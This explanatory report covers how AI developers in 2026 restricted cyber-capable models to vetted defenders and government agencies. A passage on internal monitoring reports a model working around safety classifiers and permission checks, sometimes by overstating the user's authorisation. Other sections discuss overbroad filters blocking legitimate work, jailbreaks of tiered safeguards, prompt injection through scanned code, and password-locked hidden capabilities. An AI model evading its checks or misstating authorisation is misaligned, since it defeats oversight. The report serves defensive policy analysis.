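# Sharing Cyber-Capable AI Models with National Security Customers While Restricting Other Users

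## What cyber-capable models do and why access to them is restricted

A cyber-capable AI model can find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them, with little human help. In 2026, the companies that build the strongest of these models gave full access only to customers they had vetted, including intelligence and defence agencies. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. OpenAI runs a broader scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

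A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse a system. For example, a program may accept a message longer than it has room for, which lets a stranger overwrite part of its memory. An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw. Zero-days are vulnerabilities that the software's makers do not yet know about, while N-days are public and have a fix that many machines still lack.

### From a flaw to a working attack

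*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the simple procedure Anthropic's researchers used. They put a program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess, adding debugging tools where they helped. If the guess failed, it tried again. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that a flaw existed, with steps to reproduce it and a demonstration attack.

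To cover a large project, the team had the model score every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then searched different files, starting with the highest-scoring ones. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

Running the program filters out most wrong guesses. A standard checking tool detects each forbidden memory access, so false alarms about memory errors are very unlikely. Logic flaws are harder to confirm, because a login page that admits the wrong person does not crash. Human contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000. They revealed a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash any machine running the system, along with several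 dozen other findings.

Writing an exploit comes after finding a flaw and is harder. *ExploitBench* (2026) gives models a known flaw and grades how far they get in exploiting it, from crashing the program at the lowest level to taking control of the machine at the highest. Modern systems have several layers of defence, and a single flaw often gets an attacker past only one of them, so a serious attack may need to combine three or four flaws.

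Mythos Preview differed most from earlier models in its ability to turn flaws into working exploits. Carlini and colleagues had previously asked Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best released model, to write exploits for known flaws in Firefox, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the model's ability to build exploits and link them into full attacks concerned them most and was a main reason for the restricted release.

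The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, broadly supports the developer's own results. The model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But no one was defending the simulated network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result therefore applies to small, poorly defended networks that the attacker has already entered. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

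### Why the same skill serves both sides

A company that makes mail server software and a criminal group that wants to break into that software both need to find a flaw and confirm that it is real. The company also has a use for an exploit. A software team with hundreds of reports has to decide which to fix first, and a working attack shows that a flaw matters. Carlini and colleagues give an example from the FreeBSD operating system, where reading the code might have suggested that a standard protection would block any attack. Only the attempt to write one revealed that the protection did not apply.

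Even fixing a flaw helps attackers, because the published patch shows where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch as a roadmap to the bug for anyone who wants to attack machines that have not yet installed it. A model that quickly turns patches into exploits gives everyone else less time to update.

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. The ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and independent work, which also made the model better at patching vulnerabilities. A developer therefore cannot easily remove a model's ability to attack while keeping its ability to defend.

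After a model finds software flaws, defenders have more work left to do than attackers. An attacker needs one good flaw and one machine that still has it, while a defender has to check the report, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and get it onto every affected machine. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. If attackers and defenders had received the model on the same day, the attackers would have had the easier job for some time.

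It is less clear whether defenders will benefit more than attackers in the long run. Carlini and colleagues expect that they will. They cite fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input, which also worried people at first but are now a routine part of defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, treating the balance as uncertain and partly dependent on choices about who gets access. Early evidence supports giving defenders a head start. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds that firms with access to Mythos more than doubled their disclosures of flaws within six months, relative to Chinese firms. The same study warns that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome will depend on the relative strength of the two sides.

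### The launch of Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with a programme for sharing it. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding them. Participants would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

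Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else because its safeguards were not yet good enough. Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a user can get from a model. One common kind is a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks harmful ones. An attacker can get through with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. Strict filters also block security engineers whose legitimate requests look just like an attacker's. Anthropic planned to develop stronger safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

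No rule required Anthropic to restrict access to the model. Anthropic states in the model's system card, a document on its testing and safety, that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses for catastrophic risks. The decision was a judgment about one model, so another company, or Anthropic under more commercial pressure, could have decided differently.

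Accounts of how many organisations got the model differ a little. The news outlet Axios put the total at around 40, of which Anthropic had named 12. Anthropic's own announcement lists 12 names, but one of them is Anthropic:

- Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, which run large cloud services
- Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA
- the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- the bank JPMorganChase
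- the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software
- Anthropic itself

The announcement adds "over 40 additional organizations" without naming them. Anthropic's later post, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), mentions roughly 50 initial partners, which fits the announcement better than Axios's figure does. Whichever count is right, the public could not tell who most of the recipients were.

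### The first report of NSA access

One of them, according to Axios, was the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Two anonymous sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and one said the agency was among the organisations that Anthropic had not named. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not reply.

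The report was awkward for the government because the NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which had moved in February to cut off Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". That finding lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds. The department and Anthropic had disagreed over whether the military could use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Other parts of the government had fewer reservations. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cites an unnamed official who gave the example of the Department of Energy, whose main worry is a Chinese attack on the power grid.

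Later reporting makes it more credible that intelligence agencies have some form of access. *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (Reuters, 2026) relays an Associated Press account that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on sensitive government systems under Project Glasswing. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, described a completed attack, saying in a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official told the Associated Press only that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time.

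Testing one's own systems is a defensive use. Axios could not establish what else, if anything, the NSA did with the model. This matters more for the NSA than for most customers because an intelligence agency may have a lawful mission that calls for an exploit against someone else's network, which a bank has little use for.

### Controlled service and differential access

Schemes like Glasswing depend first on how the developer delivers the model. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run it without the developer. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can then remove the model's refusals and share it with others, and the developer cannot recall it.

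Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights on computers that it or a trusted cloud company controls, and let customers send requests. Glasswing participants used Mythos Preview this way, through Anthropic's own service or those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The developer can check users' identities, filter requests and responses, keep records and close accounts. But it cannot recall an answer it has already given, so anyone who takes an exploit from a customer's files can use it.

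A developer that controls the service can treat customers differently. Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than other people get it. It rests on the view that refusing everyone also does harm, because attackers may steal a model, build their own or use an open-weight one that is slightly behind, and defenders with nothing comparable will be unprepared. A developer has three broad options, which are stricter for more dangerous models.

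| Approach | Suits | Who gets the capability | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk models | Nearly everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Attackers get it too, with little oversight |
| Manage access | Medium-risk models | Checked defenders, often in several tiers; the public gets a version with safeguards | Checks and monitoring take effort, and may shut out small organisations |
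| Deny by default | The highest-risk models | A few mature defenders under close monitoring, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments | Most defenders go without |

The right choice also depends on the customer. A large maker of operating systems can probably protect its account, and a fix it ships protects millions of people. A small water utility is an attractive target but may have no one on its staff who could use such a model, so it may gain more if a security company uses the model on its behalf. With the most dangerous models, a developer can keep all access to itself and provide a service instead, such as running simulated attacks for important organisations and telling them what weaknesses it found.

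Glasswing began near the strict end of this range. OpenAI's programme is closer to the middle, with identity checks and a more permissive model for defensive work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described plans for thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. The paper objects to limiting access to a very small group because the benefit stays narrow, outsiders cannot reproduce the results, and everything depends on one company's private decisions about whom to admit. Anthropic has since widened access, announcing about 150 further organisations in June 2026 and a programme with three access tiers in October. It also sells a public version, Claude Fable 5.2, which its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes as the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas.

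How much restricting access achieves depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. In June 2026, a government directive led Anthropic to disable its newer Mythos 5, and more than 100 security experts and industry leaders objected in a letter. The letter called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). By November, AI agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software with no human involvement, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research. Restricted access is therefore best understood as a way to give defenders time, and they get less of it as other models become as capable.

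### Four conditions for a safe arrangement

Even that limited benefit depends on four conditions.

1. **Lower tiers cannot reach the capability.** If the public version shares its weights with the restricted one, only the safeguards keep them apart, and a reliable jailbreak would give everyone what the approved customers have.
2. **Approved users are who they say they are.** A criminal who passes as a security researcher gets the model with its restrictions already relaxed.
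3. **Nothing leaks from approved users.** A leak can consist of a login, the weights themselves, or a flaw or exploit that the model has produced. Unapproved people gained access to Mythos Preview as early as April 2026.
4. **Approved users keep to the agreed uses.** A request to find a way into a server looks much the same whether the customer owns the server or is spying on its owner.

The developer can test its own filters and check its applicants, but it can see much less of what happens inside a customer's organisation, and least of all inside an intelligence agency whose work is secret.

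Suppose a defence agency uses the model to check its own mail servers. The public version reliably refuses such work, only genuine analysts have accounts, and no one at the agency uses the model on anyone else's systems. The model finds a serious flaw and writes an exploit to prove it, and an analyst sends a report containing the exploit to the contractor who maintains the servers. A criminal group that has already broken into the contractor's network copies the report. The group, which never had access to the model, can now attack any hospital or company that runs the same mail software.

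## Deciding what each group of users gets

To give a capability to only some users, a developer has to make their product differ from what other users get. It can put filters around a single model and lift them for approved customers, or train a second version that refuses less. It can also build a separate model for government, sell the results of the model's work without giving customers access to the model, or give the public a model that lacks the capability.

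| Way of separating tiers | How it works | Main cost | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, different safeguards | Filters stop risky requests from the public; approved customers get the same weights with fewer filters | Filters also stop harmless requests | A broad jailbreak gives any user the restricted capability |
| Variant trained to refuse less | Extra training changes which requests the model accepts | Another model to test and guard in every generation | Whoever gets in finds the refusals already relaxed |
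| Separate government model | The developer adapts a model to agencies' work and sells it only to them | Few customers and little outside testing | A model adapted to secret work, with fewer refusals |
| Results only | A product runs the restricted model in the background and returns findings or patches | Users cannot ask their own questions | Individual flaws, or the whole model if users can steer it |
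| Capability left out or removed | Training omits the skill or suppresses it afterwards | Lost usefulness, and sometimes a second training run | Little from a jailbreak; retraining may bring the skill back |

### One model behind different safeguards

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos tiers differ only in their safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 confirms that both have the same weights. When a Fable user asks for help with a risky security task, a classifier stops the request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The same request from a Mythos customer goes through. Anthropic can also lift safeguards one subject at a time, so a biomedical laboratory can get help with biology while the cybersecurity filters stay on.

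The arrangement takes the developer little extra work, because it trains one model and can move a customer up a tier without building anything new. Most public users lose little. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June 2026, more than 95% of Fable sessions in its early data never triggered the switch to Opus. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks that triggered the safeguards.

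Security work is where the tiers part. In July, Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers use:

- **Prohibited use** covers ransomware, other malware, stealing data and sabotaging power or water systems. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use** includes penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), writing exploits, and finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Anthropic blocks these until it has better ways to confirm who is asking.
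- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign use** covers secure coding, installing patches, investigating break-ins and taking malware apart to study it. Any block here is probably a mistake.

Anthropic deliberately blocks a lot of low-risk work. A classifier makes errors in both directions, so the company sets it to stop requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic calls this range of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This mostly hurts defenders outside the restricted tier. Later versions have reduced the problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable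 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards remained as robust.

From version 5.1, Fable lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it still blocks exploit writing. Anthropic reasons that defenders gain more than attackers from finding flaws, so long as other models could find them too. That condition is hard to apply. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that the security firm Echo gave three models the same open-source code, and they flagged 121 distinct potential flaws between them. All three flagged only one of these, and 100 came from a single model. Each model ran only once, and some of the 121 will turn out not to be real flaws. Even so, there is no simple list a classifier can check to determine whether another model could have found a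 given flaw.

### What the scores show beneath the safeguards

Tests with the safeguards off show how much capability the filters hold back. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test measures the share of 1,829 published security flaws that a model can find again. (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the standard public catalogue.) Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public with safeguards, scored 81.3% with those safeguards off.

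The previous restricted model, Mythos 5.1, scored 78.3%. So Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, did better with its safeguards off than a model that Anthropic had limited to vetted organisations in September. The three models ranked in the same order on a second cybersecurity test, CyScenarioBench, where Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6% and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. The developer therefore has to protect the filters and weights of its ordinary models too, since they soon reach the level that justified a restriction a few months earlier.

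CVE Rediscovery measures only the finding of flaws, which is the easier half of an attack, and a model may succeed by remembering a published flaw from its training data. Anthropic checked for such recall in a separate, smaller test of 21 bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code. Opus 5 and later models each recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed later.

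When it read the code, Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs. It found five of the nine that no model had recalled, while Opus 4.5 found one. The newer model is clearly better at finding flaws it has not seen before, but a test made of published flaws probably overstates its ability, because models may remember some of them. Evidence from real use avoids this problem. In June, Epoch AI, a research group, counted the vulnerabilities found over time across 21 organisations and saw a very large spike when Mythos Preview came out.

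Mythos 5.2 can also find bugs that rival models miss. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. A jailbreak of Fable that unlocked this ability would let an attacker find flaws that defenders using other models might never see.

### The jailbreak reports about Fable 5

Before Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking its safeguards in a bug bounty. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets the model to help with a range of harmful tasks. Another tester sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. However, the UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt.

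*Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, in Daily Security Review, reports that a claim to have jailbroken the model was circulating within days of the launch and that Anthropic rejected it. A report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had more effect. According to unnamed sources in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called government officials on the evening of 11 June. The sources said the report showed how to reach parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. The next day, a government directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

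Anthropic replied that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the flaw was narrow. The company said it had seen the technique reveal a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the directive did not explain the security concern in detail.

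Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, gives a fuller account. It adds that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave weaker models the same work. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and every model tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration exploit.

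This comparison is good evidence that the technique gave attackers little they did not already have. It is weaker evidence about the barrier between the tiers, because Fable 5 had done something Anthropic meant it to refuse, and nobody could be sure how far a more persistent attacker would get. Anthropic concedes that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

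Anthropic used a new classifier to fix the reported problem, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the company admitted the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

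The dispute was partly about the word "jailbreak", which covers both a trivial slip and a complete failure. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

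The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the technique gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would have been serious, but the same result today scores 0 because every scanner detects it.

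On this scale, Amazon's exploit demonstration would presumably score 0, since every model Anthropic tested could match it. That seems right for judging the immediate danger. But a rating can also fall because other companies release models with weaker safeguards, even if the developer's own filters haven't improved. Someone deciding whether a tier is secure should also ask how the attacker got past the filter and whether the same method could get the model to do more dangerous work.

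During internal use, Anthropic's monitoring caught cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. Mythos 5.1 is also somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. For both reasons, a system outside the model needs to check what each user is allowed to do.

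### A variant trained to refuse less

OpenAI distinguishes between users partly by giving them different models. In April 2026, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to accept more legitimate security requests. For example, it helps analysts examine compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software is distributed, without the source code. Approved defenders get this variant, and everyone else gets the standard model. OpenAI has continued to offer security teams special access in later generations. Echo accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security teams, and Anthropic's comparison table lists a GPT-6 Cyber with 61% on CyScenarioBench. That figure is not comparable with the Claude scores because the two companies' results come from different tasks.

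A further trained variant can suit its users better than a model with its filters lifted. Switching off an external classifier doesn't remove refusals trained into the weights, so the model may still refuse some of a security engineer's requests. Further training can remove those refusals and improve the model's performance on the tasks defenders care about.

With a separate variant, however, the developer has to test, host and guard a second model, and repeat that work for each generation. Changes also take longer, because changing the variant's own refusals requires more training and testing for everyone who uses it, whereas the developer can adjust a classifier for one customer or one kind of request.

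This design does not make the standard model any safer from jailbreaks. Training a model to refuse makes it less likely to help but mostly leaves the underlying skill in place, so someone who jailbreaks the standard version may get much of the variant's capability.

The two designs also differ in what a thief would get by stealing the weights. Anthropic's classifiers are separate from the model, so a thief who copied Fable's weights would have the same model as one who copied Mythos's. Refusals trained into the model would remain in the stolen copy, but anyone with the weights can train them away. A thief who stole a permissive variant would not have to remove them first.

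### Government models and the cost of refusing too much

A developer can go further and build a model only for government. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers. Anthropic adapted them to intelligence and defence documents and made them refuse less when working with classified material. An ordinary model may refuse to process a document marked secret, which would make it useless to an analyst whose documents all carry that marking.

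A separate model lets the developer tailor refusals to the agency's work without loosening them for other users. But it serves few customers, so each new version costs more per user and may arrive later than the commercial one. Independent researchers cannot easily test it, and the developer sees less of how customers use it. If it leaks, outsiders get a model that refuses less and handles secret work better.

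Agencies without such a model have the opposite problem. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using a commercial model whose safeguards refused some of its legitimate work. The safeguards were built for a public that might include criminals, and the same safeguards applied to the CDC.

The risk grew as developers widened their filters. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic preferred broad safeguards to a later release. A health agency with an ordinary account would have lost access to the newest model for much of its scientific work, though it would still have received answers from a capable older model instead of refusals. Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, but it still diverts most biology research tasks, now to Opus 5.

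A separate model is an expensive way to solve a problem like the CDC's. If the safeguards are filters outside the model, the developer can turn off the relevant one for a customer it has vetted, as Anthropic now does through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Either way, an agency should test its assigned tier on its real tasks before it relies on the model. Otherwise, it may discover the limits of its access during an outbreak or an attack on its network.

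### Selling the results without the model

Many organisations want their software flaws fixed but don't need to talk to the model that finds them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tier for them, on the grounds that most of the danger comes from direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model. In Claude Security, a customer selects code for Mythos to scan. Mythos returns each flaw with a category, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. A person must approve the fix. The customer cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

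This lets the developer serve many more customers with less checking. Any business on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, even if it is not in the company's verification programme for security teams. But these users cannot test their own ideas, and they get no working exploits to help them set priorities.

If the product works as intended, a dishonest customer gets only a list of flaws and fixes, though that list can still be valuable. Anthropic says the service scans code that the customer owns, but most companies' code includes open-source components that thousands of others also use. An attacker who learns of a serious flaw in one of those components could use another model to write the exploit. It would be worse if someone could steer the hidden model through the product, for example by planting instructions in the code it scans. The product's own limits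 therefore matter as much as the classifiers do in Fable.

### Leaving the capability out

All these designs keep a dangerous model behind some barrier. If the public model cannot write good exploits, jailbreaking it gives an attacker much less help.

Anthropic has done some of this already. Its public model Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remained well behind at turning them into exploits, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the model's weakness at attacks partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. While training version 5.2, the company also limited gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. It reports that those skills stayed at about the level of Opus 5.5 and that related ones, such as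 coding, did not suffer.

Exploit writing may be harder to hold back for long because the skill can come with general gains in coding, as it did with Mythos Preview. A developer can widen the gap for a while by leaving security exercises out of training, but customers will keep demanding models that understand code better. Opus 5.5's scores without safeguards suggest how quickly the gap can close.

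Researchers have looked for more thorough methods, such as unlearning, which trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, then scrambled a model's internal handling of such text. One 7-billion-parameter model's cybersecurity score fell from 44% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its general knowledge score fell by about one point.

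Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), found that unlearning mostly suppressed information without removing it. They took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the others, which could not be inferred from the retraining facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy.

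Two studies from 2025 got more durable results by producing a model that had never learned the material:

- O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. General abilities did not suffer. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.
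- Lee, Foote and colleagues, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first made a model unlearn something, then trained a partly scrambled copy to imitate its answers. The copy picked up the behaviour and left most of the hidden skill behind. At its strongest setting, the method resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing cost. The main tests used small language and arithmetic tasks.

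Neither result carries over directly to cyber-capable models. A developer can filter out the particular documents that contain facts about a pathogen, but the knowledge behind an exploit is spread through ordinary programming material. Removing everything useful to an attacker would also remove much of what makes the model good at code. Filtering did not stop the *Deep Ignorance* models from using information in the prompt, and an attacker can easily supply a manual or the code of an existing exploit.

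Filtering also produces only the weaker model, so a developer with two tiers needs a second training run for the stronger one. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) proposed a method that aims to produce both from a single run by confining the dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the network. During training, text on the chosen subject changes only that part. The developer keeps that part for approved customers and deletes it from the public version.

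Shilov, Cloud and colleagues improved gradient routing in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as it did after ordinary unlearning. The method also worked better than filtering when some of the training text was mislabeled, which matters because no one can label a frontier model's training data perfectly. It has the most obvious appeal for sharing models with national security customers, but removing biology from a small model is very different from removing a frontier model's ability to attack software.

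A developer can also lock a capability instead of deleting it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to behave like weaker models otherwise. They built the locks to test whether evaluators could uncover hidden skills, and found that evaluators usually could. Training on a few good examples of the locked task was often enough to bring the skill back without the password.

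Such a lock might still add some protection in a hosted service, where users cannot retrain the model, but it would do little against someone who had copied the weights. Even in a hosted service, anyone who learned the password could use the model's full capability, so the developer would have to keep the password from customers and add it to their requests only after checking the account.

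## Checking who is asking for access

A developer has to decide who belongs in each access tier, however it separates them. OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities that the developers refuse to others. Both ask applicants much the same questions: who they are, which organisation they belong to, whether they may act for it, what they want the model for, and whose systems they will test. An outside body such as a passport office can confirm the first answers, but the developer mostly has to take the applicant's word for the later ones. The checks continue after approval.

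### Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program

OpenAI revealed Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as a way to automate identity checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products. It has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since OpenAI announced them in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

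Anthropic's equivalent had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the requirements for each. The highest two are mainly for red teams, which test an organisation's defences by attacking its systems with permission.

| Tier | Who may apply | What applicants must show | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
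| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Adults applying for themselves, organisations, governments | An identity or business check and a description of the work; individuals also need a hardware security key | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations, including governments | Everything for Blue, a separate review, and single sign-on for staff | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval |
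| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | An identity or business check, a description of the work, and basic login security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of a working test team, background checks, and devices the organisation controls | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
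| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Permission to test critical systems, and work that Red Team Access does not allow | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and flight software |

Anthropic offers the same models, including Mythos 5.2, in every tier but changes which requests its classifiers block. OpenAI also varies the models. It says GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users and refuses fewer requests only for Red users.

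As a result, entry to Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, matters more than its name suggests. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, and a private individual with a passport and a paid plan can apply. In April, by contrast, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to only a few dozen organisations. Classifiers on the individual's account still block exploit development, but they are now the main barrier between that person and the full model.

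### Identity, organisation and authority

Anthropic asks individuals for a physical identity document, such as a passport, and may ask for a live selfie. These checks are good evidence that a real person holding a real document sat in front of the camera, but they don't show what that person intends or who will be using the account a month later.

OpenAI reduces the second problem by requiring individuals to register a hardware security key, a small device that must be present at login. OpenAI accepts only keys whose secret cannot be copied to another device, so a login saved on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. A thief with only the password cannot get in, but the owner can still lend someone the key.

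Criminals already attack identity checks elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group whose bots opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got past the automated identity checks, and saved the verified accounts for later. The group also sent victims to a fake verification page that relayed everything to the real one. When the victims completed the genuine check, the group captured the verified session.

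The group used its account bots on exchanges and marketplaces, so this is not evidence that anyone has beaten OpenAI's or Anthropic's checks. But it also tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model by more than a dozen routes. Anthropic also reports that some groups now look for a way into restricted models through trusted access programmes.

**The organisation.** According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company first completes a form. Persona, an identity-checking firm, then emails the named contact to run a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI reviews whether the company is suitable and decides which tier it gets. Anthropic asks for a legal name, an address and a registration number.

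These details show that a company exists and that its contact answers email. They do not show that it does security work, so Anthropic asks for more at Red Team Access. A testing firm can qualify with one of the following in its own name:

- a role in assigning CVE numbers to newly found flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams
- recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE catalogue
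- a recognised testing accreditation, such as CREST

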